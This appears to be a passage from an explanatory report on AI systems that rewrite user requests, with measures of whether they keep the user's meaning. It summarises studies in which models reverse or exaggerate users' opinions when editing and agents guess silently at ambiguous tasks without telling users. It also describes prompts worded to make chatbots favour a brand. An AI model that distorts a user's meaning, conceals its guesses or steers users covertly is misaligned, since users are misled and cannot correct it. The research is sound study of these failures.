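Both calls contributed to the errors. Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether humanity should abandon AI. When the model was asked to argue mildly for abandoning it, most readers thought that all 20 arguments disagreed with the idea, so the first call had already reversed the position. When it was asked to disagree mildly, the second call consistently classified the arguments as strong disagreement, but the readers did not. This was only one topic, and evidently an unusual one, since GPT-5.4 reversed only about 2 percent of opinions overall. But a rewriter both reads a message and writes a new one, so it could make either mistake.

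Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer and letting it reason more raised its score to 0.775. Even then, it turned about 30 percent of mild opinions into strong ones. It preserved neutral positions less often with the extra reasoning than without it.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 complete student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, together with an expert's feedback on each. The students had revised their own essays. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the same drafts under various instructions, including one to correct only the grammar.

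The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models made larger ones that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked to fix grammar or make minimal edits. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it changed the first claim to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, which no longer follows.

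The size of the shift partly reflects style. The researchers measured it with numerical representations of whole essays, which can change when a model removes "I" and adds adjectives. The models did both, even when told to make minimal edits. Examples such as the reversed comparison are therefore better evidence of changed meaning than the size of the shift. The models generally moved the essays further without the expert feedback, so the shift doesn't seem to be explained by feedback that invited changes beyond grammar.

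The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69 percent higher among those who let a model write much of the text than among those who had no access to one. Different tasks may explain why this looks like the opposite of what happened to GPT-5.4's mild opinions. In *Stance Drift* the model had to argue for an assigned position, while many of these participants let the model develop the essay. A model may exaggerate a position it is given but avoid taking one when the user doesn't assign it.

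The lean can also depend on the topic. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on short texts that people wrote about 13 contested topics. The models had to improve a post, or turn an argument into one, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers then estimated which side each text supported. The table shows how often new posts from a small open model and a proprietary one were classified as supporting the opposite side from the original.

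| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control* | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
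| Death penalty* | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

*The model turned an argument into a post. In the other rows it improved an existing post.

Gemma's errors on Donald Trump nearly balance, as random errors would, but almost all its errors on feminism are in the same direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues also separately analyzed posts that stayed on the same side after rewriting. On most topics, these posts still showed a lean in how strongly they expressed their view.

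Some of the reversals may be misreadings of sarcasm. One post mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Another model, Ministral, took the alarm literally and replaced the hashtag with one for climate action. If one side of a debate uses more sarcasm, such mistakes will make the rewrites lean in one direction even if the model isn't biased toward either side.

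The classifiers make mistakes too. They classified about 82 percent of the human posts on feminism correctly, and they might mistake a polite objection for support. But the same classifiers scored every model, so their mistakes can't easily explain why Gemma reversed three times as many posts against feminism as GPT-5.6 Luna.

Asking a model for its opinion gives only a rough idea of how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinions and the direction of edits was 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable views when asked directly but tended to edit posts in the unfavourable direction.

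When people read each other's edited posts, a small lean can grow. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this by letting each person's opinion depend partly on their starting view and partly on the edited posts of the people they follow. In the simplest version, the long-run change in average opinion is:

long-run change = one-off change × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The one-off change is how much a single AI edit shifts everyone's starting opinions. λ is how firmly people hold to their starting view, and m is how much of an opinion remains after an edit, both between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.3 and m at 0.9, the long-run change is about 1.9 times the one-off change. In simulations on a real Twitter network, that ratio reached 8.9. These results come from a model of society rather than from observation. The mechanism also requires people to read the edited text, so it does not apply to a search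 query that only a search engine reads.

A provider's instructions can cause this kind of lean even when they don't mention the subject. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the AI model Grok adds context to other people's posts. On 78 posts about abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, with an estimated gap of 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one that encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the lean was no longer statistically significant. Nobody could have been sure of that effect just from reading the guideline.

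### Prompts that serve someone else

A prompt's wording may also benefit someone other than the user. Many chatbots suggest prompts, and other services offer to improve the ones users write. *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2025) showed that whoever supplies these prompts can word them so that a chatbot mentions a chosen brand more often. Participants in the user study asked for shopping advice with either ordinary or manipulated prompts. They could not tell the two kinds apart, but those with manipulated prompts were more likely to notice the favoured brand in the answers.

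Lin and colleagues showed that this is possible, but not that any company does it. They recommend warning people about prompts from sources they don't trust. Their participants could read every word of the prompt and still missed the manipulation, so showing users a rewrite won't always protect them. Users can spot "four-star" in a hotel search because it is a requirement they never gave. They are much less likely to spot manipulation in a prompt that seems to ask for exactly what they wanted. Someone may need to compare the answers it produces with the answers to the user's own wording.

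## Asking, assuming openly or substituting silently

Suppose someone asks an assistant for "a hotel in Lisbon for three nights, under 300 euros". The limit could apply to each night or to the whole stay, and the two readings lead to very different hotels. The request is underspecified, meaning it fits several intents that call for different results. The rewriter still has to give the search tool a price, and it can proceed in four ways.

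The rewriting AI can ask the user, "Is 300 euros the limit per night or for the whole stay?" It can search under one reading and tell the user, "I took 300 euros as the limit for the whole stay." It can search under both readings and label the two sets of results. Or it can choose a reading and say nothing, in which case a wrong guess changes the request without the user knowing.

### What each option costs

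The best option depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the best guess is wrong, E the cost of an error that nobody catches, and q the cost of a question, including the delay. For a stated assumption, d is the cost of reading it, c is the share of errors the user catches because of it, and r is the cost of repairing a caught error. The expected costs are then:

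guessing silently = p × E

asking = q

stating the assumption = d + p × (c × r + (1 − c) × E)

In an invented example, the AI's best guess at the user's meaning is wrong 30 percent of the time. An uncaught error causes a loss of 10, and asking a question causes a loss of 1. Stating the assumption causes a loss of 0.1 and lets the user catch 80 percent of errors, each of which adds a loss of 1 to repair. The expected loss is then 3 for substituting silently, 1 for asking, and 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), or 0.94, for stating the assumption.

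The table keeps those values fixed and changes only the chance that the guess is wrong. The last column covers irreversible actions, such as booking a non-refundable room, where telling the user afterwards can't fix a wrong guess.

| Chance the guess is wrong | Guess silently | Ask | State the assumption | State it after an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
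| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.10 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.10 |

When the user can still correct the result, substituting silently is best only if the AI's guess is wrong less than about 1.4 percent of the time, and asking is best if the guess is wrong more than about 32 percent of the time. For irreversible actions, asking is best if the guess is wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

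At 30 percent, stating an assumption is only slightly better than asking, and only if the user reads it. If users catch fewer than about 78 percent of the errors, asking is better. They might catch fewer than that when the sentence about the price limit comes under a long list of hotels. The formula for silent substitution leaves out the errors users would catch on their own, so it somewhat overstates how bad silence is.

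Covering both readings can make the expected loss even lower. If a second search adds 0.3 and leaves a 5 percent chance that neither reading is right, with a loss of 10 in that case, the total is 0.3 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.8. This works for searches, where the only extra burden is a longer page of results, but not for bookings, because most users wouldn't want to pay for two hotels.

### How often vague requests lead to wrong guesses

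In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from April and May 2026. They found friction, which they define as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress, in 49.7 percent of them.

The most common source of friction was the user leaving something out and the model then misreading the request. This happened in 42.0 percent of the conversations with friction, or about 21 percent of all conversations. In another 18.8 percent of the conversations with friction, the vague request alone was the source. Vague requests therefore played a part in about three in ten of all conversations.

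People were only somewhat more precise when more was at stake. The average rating for precise wording was 21 percent higher for high-stakes tasks, such as some legal and financial work, than for trivial ones, although the high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long.

These figures depend on Claude's judgment, since it sorted the conversations into categories and the researchers saw only the totals. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Shao and colleagues had tested each question on ten public conversations. Agreement with their own labels rose from 56 to 100 percent after they revised the wording, but they used the same ten conversations both times, so the second figure is not an independent test.

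The study also can't count misreadings that didn't show up in the conversation. Its users were talking directly to the model and could often see that an answer had missed the point. With a hidden rewriter, users would probably notice fewer of the errors.

Even visible errors can be hard to repair. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction. Of the conversations in which they directly corrected the model or supplied what was missing, 61.8 percent ended productively, which Shao and colleagues define as friction leading to clarification, refinement or learning. Some of the rest involved problems that no correction could fix, such as a missing capability. Still, designers who rely on users to correct a system's guesses shouldn't assume that every correction will work.

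### Agents that guess without saying so

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do when a task leaves out information they need. They took 112 data-science tasks, in which an agent builds a predictive model from a data file, and removed one piece of information from each. They kept the original scoring so they could compare an agent's results on the complete and ambiguous versions.

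In 51 tasks, the request left out what to predict. One original task asks for a forecast of bike rentals and names the relevant column, "count". The ambiguous version renames that column "val_1", adds a decoy called "val_2" and asks the agent to "predict value". The decoy contains the same values in a different order, and the researchers adjusted it to be about as predictable as the real column. Strong models asked to identify the real column from the data were right 57 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

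In the other 61 tasks, the missing information was how the predictions would be scored. For example, one task is to spot cactuses in aerial photographs. The scoring method determines whether an agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers, but the ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task".

When the target was unclear, the five agents predicted the wrong thing in 39 to 63 percent of tasks. A coin toss would do about as well, so the more serious failure is that the agents didn't tell the user they were guessing. They could have done so, but no agent invited the user to correct its choice in more than 4 percent of its final answers.

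Gemini 3 Flash mentioned the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64 percent of runs, yet none of its final answers invited a correction. Three quarters of them named the choice it had made, which is better than silence, but a user who reads "hotels under 300 euros for your stay" may not realise that the system considered another reading. In the bike task, Gemini 3 Flash decided that the two columns counted casual and registered riders and predicted their sum, which was neither of the available targets.

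When the scoring method was missing, the silent failure rate ranged from 16 to 62 percent. This range overstates how often agents guessed wrong, because it combines two kinds of failure. In 5 to 18 percent of tasks, the agent worked toward a different measure of success. In 8 to 49 percent, it barely attempted the task, such as by submitting the same prediction for every case. GPT-5.4 Nano had the 62 percent failure rate, which included the 49 percent of tasks it barely attempted. That share fell only to 46 percent when it could ask how its work would be scored, so most of these failures seem to have had another cause.

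In a further condition, each agent could ask one question of up to 50 words before it started. Another model answered truthfully but revealed only what the agent asked about. The table shows the results for the tasks with an unclear target.

| Agent | Wrong target, no question | Wrong target, question allowed | Score, complete task | Score, ambiguous task | Score, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
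| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Every agent recovered more than half of its lost score by asking a single question. A busy colleague might answer less clearly than the model did, but in a real conversation the agent could also ask a second question.

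The agents were worse at judging when they needed to ask. When GPT-5.4 was told only that it could ask a question, it asked in 94 percent of the tasks with an unclear target, but also in 65 percent of the complete versions. Stoisser and colleagues then told the agents to ask only if they couldn't find the answer in the instructions or data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. GPT-5.4 now asked in 4 percent of the complete tasks, but in only 33 percent of the ambiguous ones. It never asked about a missing scoring method.

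Many of the needless questions were also poor. When Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about tasks with a clearly named target, 88 percent of its questions were about style.

Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask, but this fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well than the other four agents. Under the stricter instruction, Gemini asked about 94 percent of the unclear targets and 70 percent of the missing scoring methods, and it asked nothing about complete tasks. The researchers did not test the simpler remedy of telling agents to mention their assumptions in the final answer. Some agents had already noticed the ambiguity, and this remedy might have helped them more than it would help agents that hadn't.

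### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn the comparison of costs into a procedure called REVOIR. A language model first proposes several possible intents and scores how well each one fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions. For each question, it simulates the answers that users with different intents would give, updates its scores and estimates how good its best action would then be. Slightly simplified, REVOIR compares two values:

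value of asking = expected reward of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

value of acting = expected reward of acting now − cost of acting + expected benefit of any correction

The system asks only when asking is worth more than acting now. Suppose the right list of hotels is worth 10, the wrong list is worth nothing, and the best guess is right 70 percent of the time. Acting now is worth 7. If a question settles the matter but subtracts 1, asking is worth 9, so the system should ask. But if the user will always correct a wrong list, and the correction also subtracts 1, acting now is worth 7 + 0.3 × 9, or 9.7, so the system should show its best guess.

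A question is useful in this scheme only if the answer could improve the result. "Are you travelling for work?" might reveal a lot about the user, but it doesn't help if the list of hotels would be the same either way. Some other methods choose questions by information gain, the amount by which an answer reduces uncertainty about the user's intent, so they can favour informative questions whose answers wouldn't improve the result.

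The researchers compared these approaches on ambiguous factual questions, using simulated users. With GPT-5.4-mini, a version of REVOIR based on information gain and a method that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough were about as accurate as REVOIR, but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

In a second test, a simulated household assistant prepared meals for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, about six points more than a system that always asked. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as the system that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

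REVOIR also adapted when users could correct its answers. In a test with a small Llama model, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined, while every other method needed more. This is the same trade-off as in the hotel example, where acting first was better because a mistake was easy to correct.

Even when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without REVOIR, it asked very few questions. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request. However, REVOIR requires the developer to supply the costs, and it looks only one step ahead, so it may undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one.

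Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use information gain to train a small model that watches an agent work and decides when to question the user. During training, the system knows the user's true goal and gives each question this reward:

reward = average log-probability of the true goal's text after the answer − the same average before the question

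The reward is an average over the tokens, or short pieces of text, in the description of the goal. A question earns a positive reward if its answer raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. The average reward reached about 0.15 after 200 training steps, meaning the typical probability of each token in the goal rose by about 16 percent.

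The simulated user in training revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed them more freely, the model could have earned rewards for vague questions such as "Can you tell me more?"

Deng and colleagues tested the model on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6 percent without questions to 27.3 percent when the model asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0 percent.

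The gain is small partly because missing information caused only some of the failures. One agent, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 15.4 percent of tasks with vague requests and 18.0 percent with complete ones. The trained questioner raised the rate for vague requests to 17.8 percent, closing nearly all of that gap. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the average gain there, 5.4 points, is fewer than three extra tasks per agent.

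Too many questions reduced success even without counting the user's annoyance. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on how many questions the system could ask in a separate test, the success rate climbed from about 15 to over 21 percent, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that the extra exchanges cluttered the conversation and distracted the agent.

### When an answer doesn't settle the matter

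The formula for asking assumes that one question removes all doubt, which is often too optimistic. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested 14 models with users who described their tasks only vaguely. The models' first guesses were mostly wrong, and even after 15 turns, no model consistently found the right task across all three kinds of task tested.

Each model also tended to stop talking and start work at about the same point in every kind of task. The models ranked in nearly the same order, from earliest to latest, in all three areas, with correlations of at least 0.92. The timing of questions therefore seems to depend on the model as well as on how much information is still missing.

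*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) studies users who can miscommunicate or change their minds. On a simulated shopping site, letting the models ask questions raised GPT-5.5's task success rate from 43.5 to 50.8 percent and Qwen3.7-max's from 51.0 to 55.8 percent.

If a question removes only half of the wrong guesses in the invented example, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 10, or 2.5, instead of 1. Stating an assumption, with an expected loss of 0.94, would then look much better than asking, though a user who answers questions badly may also overlook or misread an assumption. If the user's answer is unclear, the system could still say which reading it is using.

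### Clarifying before a long research job

A hotel search takes seconds, so the AI can usually reasonably show its guess and let the user correct it. Deep research can run for tens of minutes and produce a long report on the wrong subject, and asking first takes little time in comparison.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research*, ChatGPT handles deep research requests in three steps. An intermediate model, such as GPT-4.1, first asks about the user's preferences, goals or constraints. An intermediate model then combines the original request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. Finally, the deep research model uses that prompt to do the research.

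The questions come before the rewriting, so they can't catch mistakes that the rewriting introduces. Suppose the user asks for a report on heat pumps and answers a question about their budget. The rewriter could still add "in the United States" to the prompt, and the guide describes no step in which the user approves the rewritten prompt. A short line before the research starts, such as "I'll look at prices in the United States", would give the user a chance to object.

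OpenAI's deep research models don't come with clarifying questions or prompt rewriting when developers use them through the API. The model needs a complete prompt and won't ask for missing information. According to OpenAI's guide, "it simply starts researching based on the input it receives." Developers can add both steps themselves, and OpenAI provides examples, but it treats them as optional because a detailed prompt may not need them. If an app forwards a user's short message directly, the research model has to guess what the user left out.

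OpenAI also suggests that developers may want to show users the record of the model's searches and tool calls, mainly so that people can check what data the model shares. The record could also help a user notice that the research has gone in the wrong direction, although much of the research time may have passed by then.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec has long included advice on vague requests. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists a guideline from the February 2025 version that reads "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The October 2025 version connects this advice to the risk of mistakes, such as an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals,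 and to ask questions as appropriate.

This is similar to comparing the consequences of asking and of assuming. The assistant could move the files into a folder and tell the user, since that would be easy to reverse. It should ask before deleting them, since that might not be. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much doubt should make it ask, and the agents in *Ambig-DS* often decided badly.

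OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent among five underlying values. It explains that models need to do more than interpret specific instructions, because they will face situations those instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want.

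Better use of context can make questions unnecessary. If the user booked three hotels last year at around 90 euros a night, a limit of 300 euros is probably for the whole stay. Context can also make a system too confident, as when ChatGPT adds "vegan" to a restaurant search. Stating the assumption lets the system use the evidence without treating it as an instruction.

The new version may not change behaviour much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For requests like the one about 300 euros, useful examples would show cases where asking a question and stating an assumption are both defensible, and would explain the choice.

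*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their developers' principles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's constitution, its set of principles for Claude models, in 84 percent of the tests, and GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's Model Spec in 79 percent. These models are now old, and each average covers nearly 50 different rules, so a model's record on asking questions could be much better or worse than its average.

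The language models that did the judging sometimes read the rules too literally. OpenAI's rule on emergencies called for generic advice and a disclaimer, so the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save someone's life and the rule was meant to prevent harm. A rewriter that checks its work against a written rule could make the same mistake.

### Are the questions worth the user's time?

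Many people use an assistant to save effort, and a question gives some of the work back to them. But *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) treats asking as one way to support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their own future by acting in the world. A question helps ensure that the system does what the user wants, while a guess might lead it to do something else.

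To measure this, they wrote 500 test messages with the help of GPT-4.1, each missing crucial information, and sent them to 25 models. Another model, o3, graded the replies and deducted four of ten points if their questions didn't address the most important gap. The average score was 24.2 percent, and 12 older models scored below 10 percent. The newest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62 and 81 percent.

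Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 67 percent, but its score fell after almost any addition to the message, even a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Products routinely add such instructions, so a model that asks good questions in a plain test may stop asking them in an app.

Every test message in the benchmark has a crucial gap, so the benchmark can detect when a model asks too little but not when it asks too much, and a model that questioned every request could score well. This matters because several agents that were allowed to ask questions did so almost every time on the complete tasks in *Ambig-DS*. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn developers against treating the benchmark's scores as targets.

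They also concede that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer the most useful answer the model can give in one turn. A stated assumption works well for these users. Someone who writes "under 300 euros" and wants to browse can look at the hotels immediately, then change the limit if the system misread it.

That argument is weaker when the user would have to wait a long time for a wrong result or couldn't reverse it. Most people would rather answer one question about the price than pay for the wrong room. They may be less patient with a question about the list's format, which the system could choose itself and change later.

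Sarkar and colleagues recommended asking early in a conversation, which can also prevent delays in long jobs. If an agent working overnight stops at midnight to ask about a price limit, the job may be delayed eight hours by a question the user could have answered in ten seconds the evening before. If the agent discovers the ambiguity only at midnight, it could search under both readings and leave the booking until morning.

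## Measuring whether a rewrite kept the meaning

Developers need to know how often a rewrite keeps the user's meaning, whether their system asks the user, states its assumptions or guesses silently. They can compare the rewrite with the original request, check what the executor produced, or ask the user. Comparing whole texts takes less work than checking each requirement separately, but every measure misses some kinds of change.

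### Similarity scores

The simplest measure counts shared words. *ImReq* (2026), which describes a tool for rewriting software requirements, uses the Jaccard index:

word overlap = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

The earlier hotel request was "a quiet hotel near the Lisbon conference centre, 12 to 15 May, under 150 euros a night, free cancellation". The table shows its overlap with three rewrites, treating each part of a hyphenated word as a separate word.

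| Rewrite | Word overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The same text with "about 150 euros" instead of "under" | 0.89 | One requirement changed |
| "top-rated four-star hotels in central Lisbon, 12 to 15 May, about 150 euros a night" | 0.35 | Most requirements lost |
| "Lisbon, conference-centre area, 3 nights from 12 May, max €149.99, refundable, low noise" | 0.19 | All requirements kept |

The only faithful rewrite gets the lowest score because it uses different words.

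Embedding similarity should handle paraphrases better. It compares the lists of numbers that a model called a text encoder produces, as in dense retrieval. For two lists u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and the bottom adjusts for the lengths of the lists. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that seven of the eight kinds of task in a standard embedding benchmark use this measure, and that developers also use it to check whether a model's answers are correct.

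A simple encoder shows why changing one word has so little effect. Suppose the encoder gives every word its own independent list of numbers and adds the lists together. The hotel request has 19 words, so replacing "under" with "about" leaves the similarity at roughly 0.95.

Real encoders are more sophisticated, but they can miss the change for another reason. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that encoders learn what a word means from the words around it. "Under" and "about" both appear before prices, so an encoder may treat them as similar in meaning. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" also get a high similarity score, and encoders have similar trouble with hedges such as "may".

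*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. After "may be available" was changed to "may very well be available", the two versions had a similarity of 0.96. Also negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured the similarity between a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed. Across 1,000 such pairs, the average similarity was 0.91. A pass mark high enough to reject most of these pairs would probably reject many good paraphrases too.

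Better training can help. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder on right and wrong answers to the same questions, and gave it the question too. Using it in existing methods for detecting unreliable answers improved results in 120 of 126 tests. But that encoder looks for one fact per answer, and the hotel request has six requirements. *ImReq* reports both word overlap and embedding similarity, warns that high scores can't rule out an added negation or a changed number, and leaves the decision to the user.

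### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For a hotel search, request A entails request B if every hotel that fits A also fits B. *Propaganda AI* (2025) uses entailment to define when two texts mean the same thing:

A is equivalent to B if A entails B and B entails A

Checking both directions also shows which way the meaning moved:

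| Rewrite of "under 150 euros" | Rewrite entails request | Request entails rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "below 150 euros" | Yes | Yes | None |
| "under 200 euros" | No | Yes | Weakening |
| "under 100 euros" | Yes | No | Narrowing |
| "about 150 euros" | No | No | Allows 160 euros and may exclude 90 |

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) makes the same point about translating mathematical statements into formal language. Checking in only one direction misses translations that are either too strong or too weak, depending on the direction.

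In practice, the check often uses a natural language inference (NLI) model. It reads two texts in order and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, which researchers call "neutral". *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) turns these probabilities into a score for each direction:

score(A → B) = P(entailment) + λ × P(neutral)

The number λ sets the partial credit for neutral pairs, and a second adjustable number balances the two directions. Partial credit makes sense for an exam answer that leaves something out, but it is riskier for a rewrite. With λ at 0.5, a query that dropped "free cancellation" could still get full credit in one direction and half credit in the other.

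*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule, which counts two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The rule is meant to allow for missing minor details, but a hotel query that dropped "quiet" would also pass, since the original request entails the shorter one.

NLI models can also reject texts that mean the same thing. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers, like "It is Paris.", with wordier ones that stated the same fact. The pairs scored only 0.29 on average, and 0.27 when one answer was a full sentence and the other a bare name. Search queries are often fragments, so an NLI model may reject many that keep the user's meaning.

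Even a perfect entailment check would reject a rewrite that added the right year to "12 to 15 May", because the original request didn't specify one. The check also gives only one result for the whole text, so a developer still has to find which requirement changed.

### Requirement recall and precision

A finer method splits both texts into separate conditions and compares them. Recall measures how much of the request survived, and precision measures how much of the rewrite came from the request:

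recall = requirements the rewrite keeps / requirements in the request

precision = conditions the request supports / conditions in the rewrite

The table applies both to the four-star hotel query.

| The request asks for | Kept? | The rewrite asks for | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel | Yes | A hotel | Yes |
| 12 to 15 May | Yes | 12 to 15 May | Yes |
| Quiet | No | Top-rated | No |
| Free cancellation | No | Four stars | No |
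| Under 150 euros a night | No | About 150 euros a night | No |
| Near the Lisbon conference centre | No | In central Lisbon | No |

Recall and precision are both 2/6, or 33 percent, but only by coincidence. Without "top-rated" and "four-star", precision would rise to 2/4 but recall would stay at 2/6.

The scores also depend on how the evaluator splits the texts into requirements. If "in Lisbon" counts as a separate requirement, both fractions become 3/7. To compare rewriters fairly, the evaluator should list the requirements before seeing any rewrites and use the same list for every rewriter. The list should cover the whole conversation, not just the last message.

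**Harmless additions.** The precision formula, taken literally, would penalize a rewriter for adding the correct year. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a study of how rewording problems affects language models, offers a more useful standard. A rewrite may add subgoals or frame a problem differently, but it must keep the same goal and set of correct answers, and must not drop, weaken, add or replace any constraint that matters to the task.

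For a search, an addition is harmless if it excludes nothing the user would have accepted. Adding the correct year is harmless by this test, but adding "top-rated" is not. "Soundproof windows" is harder to classify because it seems to follow from "quiet" but would exclude a hotel with ordinary windows on a silent street. An evaluator could calculate precision twice, first counting every unsupported condition as an error and then excusing the harmless ones.

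**Weights.** Losing some requirements does more damage than losing others. Weighted recall takes this into account:

weighted recall = total weight of the requirements kept / total weight of all requirements

Suppose the dates have a weight of 5, free cancellation 4, the price, location and type of accommodation 3 each, and quiet 2. The four-star query then scores 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. A rewrite that lost only "quiet" would score 90 percent, and one that lost only the dates would score 75 percent. Without weights, both would score 83 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, so developers should choose them before they see the results.

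A rewrite that loses a prohibition such as "don't book anything yet" should fail whatever else it kept, so no weight in an average score suits a prohibition. An average can hide the loss. If a request had twelve features and three prohibitions, a rewrite that kept all twelve features but lost all three prohibitions would still have a recall of 80 percent. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied the summaries that AI agents write when they run out of context. In real coding sessions, these summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Recall is therefore more informative when developers report it separately for each kind of requirement.

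**Comparing formal queries.** When a request ends up as a database query, a program can do the splitting. In their benchmark of conversational database queries, Liu and colleagues extract a "commitment set" from each query, which lists its filters, the columns it shows, and its grouping, sorting and row limits. Their test for drift compares the sets before and after a user's message:

drift occurs if the earlier set is not fully contained in the later set

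The test detects when a user changes their mind, but it could also check a rewriter if both the request and the rewrite were written as formal queries. Anything only in the request's set would be an omission, and anything only in the rewrite's set would be an addition. The benchmark's own test ignores additions, so it would miss the added "four-star".

The program also stores each condition with its value blanked out, as in "region = ?" for "region = 'West'". If only the value differs, the program can detect that the user changed a value rather than removed a condition.

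Detecting that a query changed is much easier than checking that it changed correctly. After users revised a request, all 12 models tested changed their queries in at least 94.9 percent of cases, but only about 45 to 55 percent of the revised queries returned the correct result.

### Asking a model to compare the texts

Many researchers use a language model as a judge, giving it the original request and the rewrite and asking whether the meaning changed. They usually report the share of rewrites in which the judge finds no change. A judge can handle paraphrases and context that simpler measures fail on, but its answer depends heavily on its instructions.

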